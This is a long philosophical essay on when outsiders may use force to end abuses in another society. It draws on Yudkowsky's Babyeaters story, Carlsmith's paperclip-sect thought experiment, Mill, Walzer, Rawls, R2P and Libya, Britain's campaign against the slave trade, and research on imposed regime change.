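Human adults might reply that they are glad to have had childhoods that included scraped knees and heartbreak, but Babyeater adults are also glad to have gone through the winnowing. Ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children, however, don't survive it, which is why a commenter on Watts's blog objected that the discussion had mostly been about the morality of the 1% who do. Babyeater children also suffer far greater harm and beg the adults to stop, whereas few humans of any age would ask to lose bodily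 pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles altogether. These differences make rescuing the Babyeater children much easier to justify. But they are differences of degree, and they will not persuade a species that finds any pain horrifying.

The narrower rule does better at limiting what rescuers may do. An adult who wants to keep the capacity for pain is nobody's victim, so the rule gives the Superhappies no reason to take it away from her. One reader suggested that humans could have pain switched off by default and choose to turn it on later, which would address the complaint about children and leave adults free. The humans' plan for the Babyeaters also goes further than the rule allows, at least where they would kill adults because prisons are expensive. Another reader suggested keeping the adults away from the children and modifying only the young who were not yet sentient, so that no sentient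 being would have to die or change. Both suggestions may be impractical, but they show how different rescuing victims is from remaking a species.

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman consider a similar possibility, that aliens might harm humanity for ethical rather than selfish reasons. For example, aliens who value ecosystems might destroy humanity to stop it from damaging the Earth's. They would be acting on their own ranking of worlds. But aliens who cared about individual animals could appeal to victims, since humans kill billions of animals for food every year. Humans therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to want strict limits on what anyone may do in the name of victims.

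### Objections from readers

Akon thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could. Several readers disagreed. One argued that the Babyeaters' refusal proved the offer was no compromise, since fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it from a stronger position. Another asked what people would think if advanced Babyeaters had made a one-sided offer to primitive Superhappies and then destroyed their ship when they refused. He thought humans should cooperate with whoever had cooperated, whatever their morals, and so should side with the Babyeaters. These are good objections to calling the deal fair, but they don't show that a rescue would be wrong. The children had no part in these dealings, and an agreement that was perfectly fair to every adult could still let parents eat them. For the same reason, a third reader's suggestion that humans leave the Babyeaters' customs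 alone and expect the same in return doesn't show that a rescue would be wrong either.

Two readers argued about whether changing the Babyeaters would amount to killing them. One said he would consider it murder if someone forcibly turned him into a completely different person, even if it did him no other harm, and that doing this to a whole species would be genocide. The other agreed that a large enough change to someone's brain is murder. But he thought that ending a culture without killing anyone is not genocide, and that stopping people from eating their children leaves them alive and still themselves. So the first reader has a strong objection to rewriting adults' minds, but it doesn't extend to restraining them.

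A commenter on Watts's blog doubted that the humans understood what they were seeing. For all they knew, Babyeater children believed that anyone who got eaten went straight to heaven. Another commenter answered that the Babyeaters' own records describe intense sympathy for the children's pain. That is a good answer within the story, because the humans have an enormous archive and a translation program that apparently works, but real outsiders usually know much less about the people they hope to rescue.

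The commenters also argued about whether one species can call another's suffering "mild" or "extreme". Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for some people and a hardship for Bill Gates, so the severity of suffering seems to depend on what the sufferer is used to. The reply was that the sufferer's experience should therefore count, not the observer's revulsion. By this standard, the Superhappies misjudge humans, because they are horrified by pains that humans bear easily. Humans also can't condemn the Babyeaters just because the sight of them is disgusting. They have to show that being eaten alive is terrible for the child, which is easy to believe.

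Someone else asked why the Superhappies, who are willing to change themselves enough to eat infants, don't also change themselves to accept that some pain is part of human life. That would work if they only want to stop feeling distressed about humans, but it would do nothing to help human children, just as the country could not help the valley's girls by training its own citizens not to care about them. Someone who wants to protect victims should refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to them.

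One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* concluded that if real people's values would not converge under coherent extrapolated volition, those who expect this ought to exterminate the people they disagree with before an AI is strong enough to stop them. He did not find this "so intuitively nice". His conclusion follows only if a difference in values is enough to justify killing. The example of the Babyeaters doesn't establish whether it is, because they both have different values from humans and have victims.

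### People who like paperclips

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates having different values from harming victims in a 2024 essay in his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI. He starts from a standard example in discussions of AI risk, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything, including people, into them. Carlsmith thinks this example mixes the fear that the AI will kill everyone and take their things with the fear that its values will shape the future, which will then contain almost nothing worthwhile.

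Carlsmith examines the second fear without the first by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. It arose in the 1960s and has been growing since. Its members are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their back yards, and the rich ones own warehouses. He asks whether this is a problem for anyone else. A liberal society lets other people spend their time collecting stamps or watching bad television.

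He explains this with the idea of boundaries. People divide the world into spheres, such as a person's body, a house or a country's territory, and each sphere has someone entitled to run it. Many moral rules protect these boundaries by forbidding theft, assault and invasion. A meddling preference is a preference about what other people do inside their own spheres. Someone has a meddling preference if she is angry that her neighbour spends his own money on paperclips, but not if she is angry that he stole the wire.

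Carlsmith doesn't think boundaries are absolute. Parents may not torture their children in their own living room, and some abuses justify crossing a national border. He expects similar problems with people who abuse digital minds on their own computers. But he observes that the usual reason for crossing a boundary is to stop someone from violating another boundary inside it. The Babyeaters fit this pattern, because a child's body is not part of its parent's sphere. Carlsmith thinks it significant that Yudkowsky had humans attack a species that eats conscious, suffering children, rather than one that merely wastes its resources on paperclips.

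Carlsmith finds the same pattern in Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he would want to change a lot, and encouraged him to think of taking over as "world optimization" instead of world domination. But to make this attractive, Yudkowsky gave the aliens wars or something like factory farming, so that Fridman would have suffering to relieve. Yudkowsky also summed up the case by saying that the aliens want the world to be one way and Fridman wants it to be another. Carlsmith replies that for a liberal, "that's not good enough", since people's preferences conflict all the time.

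In Carlsmith's version, Fridman wakes up among peaceful paperclip makers who don't suffer but aren't very happy either. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps escape to another planet, even though he likes fun much more than paperclips. Since the aliens' values are at least as strange as before and Fridman is just as powerful, most of the case for a takeover must have come from the suffering.

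Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman was too nice to slaughter the aliens on his way out, even when there was suffering to stop. Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it. The aliens don't want to die, which is itself a reason not to kill them. This doesn't oblige anyone to help a sadist get what he wants.

### Defending, competing and attacking

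Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip sect becomes powerful. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than other people, and they make everyone richer. They gain money and influence entirely by legal means, until analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith also stipulates that they will keep respecting everyone's rights. Other people will have large, secure back yards in which to pursue joy, love and understanding, but most of the universe's resources will go into paperclips.

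He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he distinguishes three ways people might oppose others with different values, and thinks each needs a different justification.

Defending a boundary is the easiest use of force to justify. If the sect tried to kill its neighbours or seize their land, the neighbours could defend themselves in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Rescuing a Babyeater child also falls into this category, because it defends someone else.

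The neighbours might also compete with the sect for resources that nobody owns yet. Carlsmith compares this to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory. Distant galaxies don't meaningfully belong to humanity, so a sect that got there first would not be robbing anyone. Its rivals may try to get there sooner, but they can't claim to be defending their own territory.

Finally, if the neighbours attacked the sect to stop it from using its own property for paperclips, they would be the aggressors, even if their plans for the property were much better. Carlsmith adds that the more differences people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking for either violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

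### Where the distinction is hard to apply

Someone who ranks whole worlds may not accept any of this. Philosophers call such a ranking an axiology, and Carlsmith admits that most axiologies ignore boundaries, because they count what happens everywhere. A classical utilitarian thinks value is lost whenever someone collects stamps but would have enjoyed Mozart more. With enough power, he might even see a reason to replace human bodies with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. For him, the Babyeaters and the peaceful paperclip makers differ only in how much value is at stake. If the paperclip makers controlled enough galaxies, the happiness missing from their world could outweigh all the pain in the Babyeaters' world.

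He can still respect boundaries for practical reasons, but these weaken as he becomes stronger and more certain. The argument that others could turn his rule against him has the same weakness, because someone who expects to remain the strongest won't worry about that. To restrain him even then, one would have to persuade him that the paperclip makers are entitled to their paperclips. Carlsmith thinks many humans already accept something like this, but he doesn't claim every rational agent would.

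Children are a problem even for people who accept boundaries. Eating children alive is an easy case, since a child's life is not the parents' to dispose of. But parents have to make many choices for their children, and Carlsmith says it is contested which parts of a child's life they should control. The paperclip sect presumably brings up its children to love paperclips. If that is within the parents' sphere, so is much of what the valley's elders teach. If it isn't, almost any upbringing has victims, and outsiders who dislike a group's values can always claim they are only protecting the children.

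One reasonable limit is to ask what the child loses and whether she could get it back. A girl who learns to love paperclips can give them up at thirty more easily than she could undo a forced marriage at fourteen, and a Babyeater child who is eaten doesn't live to reconsider anything. This test would count the beatings and forced marriages as harm, but not most religious teaching. Taking girls out of school at twelve is harder to classify, because it can leave them unable to imagine or manage another life. The test also counts against the Superhappies if the change they want to make to human children is permanent.

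It may also be unclear who owns what. Carlsmith asks when something comes to belong to someone, and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He also asks whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help many poor people who want to make staples. The answers matter because whether the neighbours are competing or attacking depends on whether the resources already have an owner. Rivals may race the sect for a galaxy until the sect claims it, but taking it after that would be stealing, so a rule like this rewards whoever moves first.

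A peaceful future may also be bleak. In Carlsmith's scenario, everyone's rights are secure and nearly everything still becomes paperclips. A person could agree that no one had wronged her and still think that the future had lost almost all its value. Under the distinction between victims and mere difference, that loss is just as great, but she may not kill to prevent it. She may still try to persuade the sect's children, outbid the sect, or campaign for a law that reserves some of the galaxies for other uses, as long as it applies to everyone. Carlsmith's question about taxation suggests that there may be many options between accepting a bleak future and starting a war.

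The scenario also depends heavily on knowing that the sect will keep its word once it is dominant. Carlsmith stipulates this, but real neighbours would have to guess. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the sect would one day take their houses, some of them would call an attack self-defence. The Babyeaters could have made the same argument about humans, who had been planning to sterilise them, and they would have been right to be afraid.

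Carlsmith doesn't claim his view is neutral. Liberals take a stand when they tolerate paperclips and forbid torture chambers, and he thinks drawing that line probably requires specific human values. The Superhappies would draw it elsewhere. This may be unavoidable, but a line that forbids only serious harm to unwilling individuals leaves far more ways of life alone than one that forbids whatever the strongest party dislikes. The humans in the story could have offered the Babyeaters the narrower line and asked the Superhappies for the same.

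## When one society may use force to change another, and what has come of it

Yudkowsky invented his aliens, so he could make it obvious that they had victims. Mill considered a less clear-cut case when he asked whether anyone should send an army to stop Mormon polygamy.

### Mill on the Mormons

Mobs in the United States killed the Mormons' founder, Joseph Smith, and drove out his followers, who settled around the Great Salt Lake in 1847. From 1852 their church openly taught that a man could marry several women. The British press was outraged, and one writer proposed a "civilizade" to end the practice.

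In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that nobody disapproved of Mormon polygamy more than he did, because it chained the women and freed the men from equal obligations to them. But he opposed sending an expedition to end it. He argued that the wives had married as voluntarily as other women did, and that since custom everywhere taught women that they needed marriage above all, many would naturally prefer sharing a husband to having none. The Mormons had also moved to a remote place and asked no other country to recognise their marriages. Mill wrote that he was not aware that "any community has a right to force another to be civilised".

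He attached three conditions: the Mormons must not attack other nations, they must let anyone who is dissatisfied leave, and the people who suffer under the law must not have asked outsiders for help. Outsiders could still send missionaries and argue against polygamy in their own countries.

The valley's elders break Mill's condition that people be free to leave, because they beat those who try. If a girl gets a letter out to the police, his condition that no one inside has asked outsiders for help fails too. Mill doesn't say what outsiders may do when a condition fails, but his argument against sending an army no longer applies.

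The condition about appeals is the weakest, because the people who are worst off may be unable to ask. A wife whose husband reads her letters will look satisfied to outsiders. Mill argued ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women*, that men brought women up to accept their own subordination, which makes their silence poor evidence of consent. He was also wrong to call the Mormons the first people to make their land habitable. The Ute and Shoshone already lived there, so the settlers he wanted others to leave alone had themselves intruded on their neighbours.

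### How plural marriage ended

Mill was arguing against an expedition from abroad. His argument applies less clearly to the United States, which acquired Utah's land from Mexico in 1848 and governed it as a territory. In 1857 President James Buchanan sent about 2,500 soldiers to install a new governor. As the troops approached, a Mormon militia murdered about 120 emigrants passing through Utah. The standoff ended in a settlement that left polygamy alone.

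After that, Congress relied mainly on the law. It banned bigamy in the territories in 1862, but local juries would not convict. The Edmunds Act of 1882 made it a crime for a man to live with more than one wife and barred polygamists from voting or holding office. Federal courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. An act of 1887 dissolved the church as a corporation and let the government seize most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld this act in May 1890, and that September Woodruff told Mormons to enter no more plural marriages. Utah became a state in 1896, with a constitution that forbids polygamy.

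Not all of the women wanted this. In 1870 several thousand rallied in Salt Lake City against a federal bill to suppress polygamy. But Ann Eliza Young, who had left the church's president, Brigham Young, toured the country lecturing against polygamy. Mill's condition about appeals doesn't settle which women to heed when they disagree. The 1887 act also took the vote away from all of Utah's women, who had had it since 1870, so a campaign its supporters described as rescuing women left them with fewer political rights.

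The pressure worked on the main church, although breakaway groups still practise polygamy. It worked without a war, but Congress had advantages that few outsiders have. It already governed the territory, could keep up the pressure for decades, and could offer statehood in return.

### The peoples Mill left out

In 1859, Mill asked in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* when one country may fight to change another's government. He argued against it mainly because freedom won by foreigners rarely lasts. People who have not cared enough about freedom to risk fighting for it will probably not defend it once the foreign army goes home. He made an exception where another foreign power is holding a people down, because outside help then only makes the fight fair again.

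This argument works only if the oppressed have some chance of winning when they care enough. That may be true of a nation under an unpopular king, but a twelve-year-old girl cannot defeat her elders to prove that she deserves freedom, and neither can a Babyeater child.

Mill also confined these rules to what he called civilised nations. In an extract that circulates as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he argued that international morality depends on reciprocity and "barbarians will not reciprocate". He added that such peoples were still at a stage where foreign conquest was likely to benefit them. Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

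This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about Utah. He called polygamy a step backwards in civilisation but still denied that anyone had the right to civilise the Mormons by force. He denied Indians the same protection because he classed them as barbarians, and the power that wanted to rule them decided who counted as one. Someone who accepts only the argument about reciprocity could keep a much narrower exception, based on conduct, for groups that have broken their agreements, and it would apply to European states too.

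### Walzer's presumption against intervention

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer developed Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), without Mill's division of peoples into civilised and barbarous. In *Mill's "A few words on non-intervention"*, Walzer (2007) recalls that Mill's essay was a favourite of the antiwar movement, but observes that neither the left nor the right has been consistent about intervention. The right wanted to roll back Soviet tyranny, and many on the left would probably have supported sending troops to end apartheid.

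Walzer thinks foreigners should presume that a state's government fits the community it governs. They don't know enough about the community's history and internal conflicts to judge otherwise, and its members have a right to work out their own politics, even if the result is not liberal. The presumption is about how foreigners should act and doesn't bind citizens, who may know that their government is a tyranny and are free to rebel.

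Walzer allows three exceptions. Outsiders may help a distinct community that is already fighting for independence. They may enter a civil war to balance another foreign power's intervention. They may also use force against a government that is massacring or enslaving people, because nobody can seriously claim that such a government represents the community it is attacking. One of his examples is India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which stopped a massacre and was followed by the independence of Bangladesh. India also wanted to weaken Pakistan, but Walzer thinks mixed motives are acceptable if the intervention serves the victims.

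If the valley were an independent state, Walzer's threshold would probably rule out using force against it. Forced marriages and beatings are terrible, but he reserves force for much worse abuses, and he would rely on the valley's own people to change its customs. His view is less convincing if the elders stop them from organising and arguing, because then nobody can infer from the outcome what the community would have chosen.

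### Rawls's decent peoples and outlaw states

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argues that liberal societies should tolerate some foreign societies that are not liberal. He calls a society a decent people if it does not attack others, secures a short list of human rights and consults its members' groups before making decisions. The list includes life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience and personal property, but not democracy or equal access to office. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims may hold the highest offices but members of other religions can practise freely and have a say. He thinks liberal societies should treat it as an equal and not even offer it subsidies to become more liberal.

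An outlaw state is one that refuses to follow these rules, by waging aggressive war or seriously violating human rights. Liberal and decent peoples may condemn outlaw states, impose sanctions on them and, in grave cases, use force against them.

In a footnote, Rawls considers a case much like that of the Babyeaters. He imagines an advanced society resembling the Aztecs that harms no other country, but enslaves its lower class and keeps the younger slaves for human sacrifice. He would first tell this society that it can't take part in international cooperation unless it respects human rights. If the abuses were egregious and sanctions failed, he would accept armed intervention. His test for an intolerant sect protected only tolerant people, while this rule also protects victims within the intolerant society.

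Rawls would not count the valley as a decent society if its elders gave the girls no hearing and married them off against their will. Even then, he might not send soldiers, because he reserves force for grave cases where milder measures have failed.

### The cosmopolitan objection

Cosmopolitans hold that states and peoples matter in international ethics only for the sake of individuals. Several have objected that Rawls tolerates the oppression of individuals in the name of respecting peoples. Kok-Chor Tan finds this inconsistent with Rawls's liberalism at home. He argues that a liberal state would not let a church deny its members the vote, so liberals should not count a country as a member in good standing when its government does the same. Simon Caney argues that a society could meet Rawls's definition of decency and still discriminate by race or sex, and that Rawls's reasons for his short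 list of rights support a longer one. Fernando Tesón thinks governments have standing only if they protect their people's rights, so a tyranny has no right to be left alone.

Rawls would reply that a decent people already meets a minimum standard of human rights, and that its members can reform it themselves. If foreigners treated it with contempt, they would weaken the reformers and hurt the self-respect of the people they wanted to help. He allows people to disapprove of Kazanistan and criticize it freely, but their governments may not use state power to change it.

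The cosmopolitans seem right that a dissenter in Kazanistan has as strong a claim to freedom as a dissenter in Canada. Respect for her people does little for a woman who is barred from becoming a judge. But her claim doesn't settle whether a foreign army should enforce it, because an invasion would risk her life and the lives of neighbours who never agreed to that risk. Tan accepts that liberal states can refuse to tolerate a regime without invading it. He and Rawls are therefore closer on armed force than the objection suggests, and they disagree more about public criticism and diplomatic pressure. Tesón goes further, and he defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq on humanitarian grounds.

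### The usual tests, applied to Libya

Writers on just war usually ask whether a war has a just cause, is a last resort, will do harm proportionate to the good, and has a reasonable prospect of success. In 2011, Libyans rebelled against Muammar Gaddafi. In March, as his army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces until rebels captured and killed him in October.

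The cause for intervening in Libya looked just in March 2011. Gaddafi's forces had shot protesters, and he had threatened to show the rebels in Benghazi no mercy. In 2016, a committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. Both judgments may be reasonable, because a threat can justify action on the evidence available and later turn out to have been smaller than it looked. But the people who act have a duty to check how serious the threat is.

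Whether force was a last resort is harder to judge. The Security Council had imposed sanctions only three weeks earlier, too recently for them to have worked, and the African Union was trying to mediate. But if governments had waited for the talks to fail, they might have been too late to protect anyone. So before using force, outsiders should have to try only the alternatives that have a real chance of working in time.

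Whether force is proportionate and likely to succeed depends on its goal. Aircraft stopped a column of tanks on a desert road. Overthrowing the government took seven more months of war, and NATO had no comparable means of creating a new one. By 2014 Libya was in another civil war. The strikes that protected Benghazi therefore pass these two tests much more easily than the campaign to help the rebels win. Governments should have applied the tests again when their aim changed, instead of relying on their judgment from March.

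### The responsibility to protect

The Security Council's resolution on Libya drew on the responsibility to protect, or R2P, a principle states developed after the failures in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. The UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously in 2005. Under it, each state has a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, other states may act together through the Security Council. The threshold is high and close to Walzer's, so a government's illiberalism alone does not meet it.

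Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto action. Russia and China abstained on Libya, but they complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into regime change, and they then vetoed several resolutions on Syria. allAfrica's *A Growing Gap Between Principle and Implementation* describes a code of conduct under which Council members would not vote against credible resolutions to stop mass atrocities. By 2022, 121 states had signed it, but signing doesn't remove a member's veto. The same article credits the responsibility to protect (R2P) with successful mediation in Kenya and The Gambia.

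Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the principle "an unfulfilled promise" on its twentieth anniversary, although a global survey had found broad support for it. The UN Secretary-General's *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026) focuses on making prevention part of ordinary public policy, including in stable periods and after conflicts. When the General Assembly debated that report on 6 July 2026, one speaker said the gap between states' commitment to the principle and its consistent application was widening, according to the United Nations transcript.

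States still debate the responsibility to protect (R2P). According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 141 states have spoken in these debates since 2009, on behalf of 179. But agreeing with the principle requires very little of a government, while intervening can mean spending money and losing soldiers, and R2P doesn't give governments a motive to do so.

### What Britain paid to stop the slave trade

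Britain is the best-known example of a state that did pay. It had dominated the Atlantic slave trade until Parliament banned it in 1807, and it spent the next sixty years trying to stop everyone else. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the effort cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They itemise the economic losses as follows:

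| Source of loss | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies for traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

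These items add up to 1.95%, and the difference from the stated total equals the line for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another item. More importantly, most of the total is income that Britain gave up by ending its own part in slavery while its competitors carried on. That was a real sacrifice, but giving up profits from a wrong is different from spending money on a rescue. Kaufmann and Pape compare their total with untied development aid from rich countries, which averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. Britain's direct spending on suppression and compensation comes to only 0.14%.

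Suppression was also slow. Traders could avoid British patrols by changing flags, since international law protected merchant ships in peacetime. Ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Britain began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. It fought a short war with Brazil in 1850, after which Brazil enforced its own ban. Cuba followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the idea that states may use military force to uphold an agreed humanitarian norm came from this campaign.

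Kaufmann and Pape argue that citizens' concern for strangers is not enough to make a state accept heavy sacrifices. The core of the British antislavery movement consisted of Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as part of a corruption that endangered England's own soul. They were a minority, but they could insist on their programme when the two main parties were closely matched. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. These findings are compatible, because members could vote on principle even if party politics decided whether they won.

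Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because it was the most expensive one in modern history, and they know of only one that clearly meets their definition. A single extreme case can show that costly moral action is possible, but not how often states would take it or whether the causes they identify would produce it again. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws a more cautious lesson from the campaign, that liberals should use force sparingly and think harder about alternatives, without expecting those to be easy.

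### Whether imposed regimes become democratic

Many interventions aim to replace a government, on the theory that a better one will end the abuses. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten tested whether replacing a government brings democracy. They define foreign-imposed regime change as a case in which one government removes another state's effective leader by force or coercion, and that state remains formally sovereign afterwards. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, counts 107 cases in their data, from 1821 to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Their main statistical analysis, in *Forced to Be Free*, covers seventy cases from the twentieth century.

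On average, states whose governments were replaced by foreign powers gained little democracy compared with similar states that had kept their governments, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. It made no difference whether the intervener was a democracy. In the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten explain that removing only the leader works worst. The new ruler often has little support at home, depends on foreigners and avoids elections that he might lose, as the Shah did in Iran after 1953. Building institutions helps, but only in countries that are fairly rich, are not deeply divided and have governed themselves democratically before.

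West Germany and Japan, the usual success stories, were industrial countries with little ethnic division. France, Belgium and the Netherlands also became democracies again in 1945, but the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had displaced, so we can learn little from them about creating democracy where there was none. Downes and Monten call it a paradox that the weak and poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democratic.

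In an essay reposted as Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reports that more than 40% of states that had regime change imposed on them had a civil war within ten years. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke find that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them.

Peceny finds the argument persuasive but thinks the definition leaves out too much. It excludes the settlement that foreign force helped to impose in Bosnia in 1995, and cases such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an ally to liberalise without deposing its leader. Some of these cases went fairly well, but the definition also excludes many failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola. Peceny suspects that the added successes and failures would roughly cancel out, but nobody can know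 without doing the analysis.

### Who does this, and why

Governments have tried to impose regimes on one another for centuries. Owen (2002), in *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, identifies 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote institutions in another. Owen (2011), in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, starts in 1510 and counts more than 200, including attempts to preserve a regime as well as change one.

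These interventions cluster in three periods. From the 1520s to the 1680s, European rulers fought to make their neighbours Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist. From the 1760s to the 1850s, the rival regimes were republics, absolute monarchies and constitutional monarchies, and from the 1910s to the 1980s they were communism, fascism and liberal democracy. States usually promoted their own institutions. Liberals who want to remake another society are therefore continuing an old practice, and others who followed it would have remade liberal societies too, just as the Superhappies would have remade humans.

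Rulers have tried to convert other states out of fear as well as moral conviction. In his *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (2012), Mark Haas explains that they feared a rival ideology both because it might inspire rebels at home and because they expected states that held it to become enemies. They expected to be safer once they had converted a neighbour, but the attempt also terrified the neighbour, which raised the danger for both sides in the meantime. Owen thinks these contests fade when one kind of regime visibly outperforms the others, as liberal democracy did in the 1980s. Haas replies that the losing side may then feel more threatened than ever, and he wishes Owen had said more about when promotion by force succeeds.

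Owen's count shows that forcible promotion is common and clusters in times of fear, but not that most of these wars protected anyone. A ruler who imposed Calvinism on a Catholic town may have sincerely believed he was saving souls, but he was acting on his own judgment of which world was better, and the townspeople might not have thought they needed saving.

### Public support for such wars

In democracies, leaders also have to consider what voters will accept. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published survey experiments in 2020 that tested whether a country's human rights record changes support for attacking it. In their scenario, a country is about to build its first nuclear bomb, and respondents say whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. Respondents are randomly assigned to read either that the country imprisons or tortures people for their beliefs or that it doesn't,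 so a difference in support can be attributed to the human rights record.

People were more willing to attack a country that violated human rights. They saw it as more threatening and had fewer moral qualms about fighting it. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 4,002 American adults in 2023, support for a strike was 37.3% if the country respected human rights and 47.9% if it violated them. The researchers also varied whether the country was an American ally and found no sign that respondents excused an ally's abuses.

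The strike described to respondents would destroy nuclear sites but would not free the prisoners. A bad human rights record therefore made respondents more willing to support a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous, even though the war wouldn't end the abuses. A government that wanted such a war for other reasons could gain support by publicising real abuses that it has no plan to end. The experiments also don't show whether support would survive casualties, since respondents faced no real losses from the war they approved.

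### What selection hides

Nobody assigns invasions by lot. Owen found that the targets of forcible promotion tended to be unstable already, and unstable countries often do badly whether or not anyone invades them. The observed gap *G* between targets and other states is therefore the sum of two things:

*G* = *E* + *S*,

where *E* is the effect of the intervention on the targets and *S* is the gap that would have existed without it. Suppose that 20% of other states become democratic, that only 10% of the targets would have done so if left alone, and that 15% of them do so after an invasion. Then *G* is −5 percentage points, *S* is −10 and *E* is +5. The invasions helped, but a simple comparison makes them look harmful. With different numbers, it could just as easily make harmful invasions look good.

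Downes and Monten try to remove *S* by matching, comparing each target with states that were similar in wealth, diversity and other measured ways. Peceny reports that efforts to build institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy in a model with all 6,618 observations, but that the relationship was significant only at the 10% level in the matched samples. Some of that weakening may come from the matched samples being smaller. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as how determined a local opposition was or what the intervener secretly knew about its chances.

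So the evidence gives a general reason to distrust promises of democracy after an invasion, especially in a poor and divided country. It doesn't show that intervention never helps, or that a country resembling West Germany would fail. It is much less useful for judging rescues. If an invasion stopped a massacre but left behind a dictatorship, Downes and Monten would record no democratic gain, even though the invasion had saved lives. A fair test of rescue would have to compare deaths with and without intervention, and include places such as Rwanda, where outsiders mostly stayed away.

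The data on regime change also omit campaigns against a single practice that leave the government in place. Britain made Brazil stop importing slaves without deposing its emperor, and Congress made the Mormon church give up polygamy while Woodruff remained its president. A narrow demand may be easier to meet, because the leaders can comply and keep their positions. But both cases are famous partly because they worked. Without a count of similar campaigns that failed, the valley's neighbours can't use these two to estimate their own chance of success.

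## Simulated and distant communities

The valley is a few hours' drive from the nearest police station. Suppose it were on a planet 500 light years away, with the same elders and the same girls. Their lives would be no different, but outsiders could do much less to change them.

### Whether distance weakens the reason to act

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference. If we ought to pull a drowning child out of a nearby pond, we ought to help a starving child on another continent too. Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, thinks that nearness can strengthen a duty to rescue, even when all else is equal. Their dispute is about how much people must give up to help. Kamm can agree with Singer that a beating is just as bad for a distant child as for a near one.

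The strength of a reason to intervene does not depend on anyone's ability to act on it. Let *G* be the good that a successful intervention would do, *q* the chance that it succeeds, and *K* what would be lost by trying. Someone who judges by expected consequences should try only if *qG* > *K*. Distance does not change *G*, but it lowers *q* and usually raises *K*.

At 500 light years, *q* would be tiny. A report of a forced marriage would be 500 years old when it arrived, and a ship would need at least another 500 years to get there. The ship could only help girls born centuries after the one in the report, and the custom might have died out by then. The Mormon church, for example, openly taught plural marriage for only 38 years.

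Because the universe is expanding, nothing we send could ever reach some distant galaxies. If the elders of a community there beat children, we can still think it terrible, but *q* is zero and nobody has a duty to intervene. If a discovery made the journey possible, the reason to help would apply at full strength, which suggests that only the opportunity had been missing.

We may be able to affect a world that can never affect us. If someone buries a bomb with a timer set for 300 years, his victims can't do anything to him, but he still wrongs them. So people can have reasons to protect others who will never be able to harm or repay them. But isolation removes the reasons that depend on self-defence or fear of retaliation. There would be hardly any case left for using force against a sealed-off sect that only made paperclips.

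### The fear of exporting oppression

Sometimes people create the distance themselves. If the elders wanted to leave for another star, outsiders could set conditions before the ship departed, but they might never catch it afterwards. Anyone who built or paid for the ship would have helped create the new community, so they would be more responsible for it than for a society that arose without them.

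The British astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that space settlements could easily become tyrannies, because whoever controls the air supply has power over everyone who breathes it. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives about a 70% probability that if humans or their successors settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. They might spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations full of creatures that feel pain, or build large machines whose component programs suffer. His estimate leaves out happiness.

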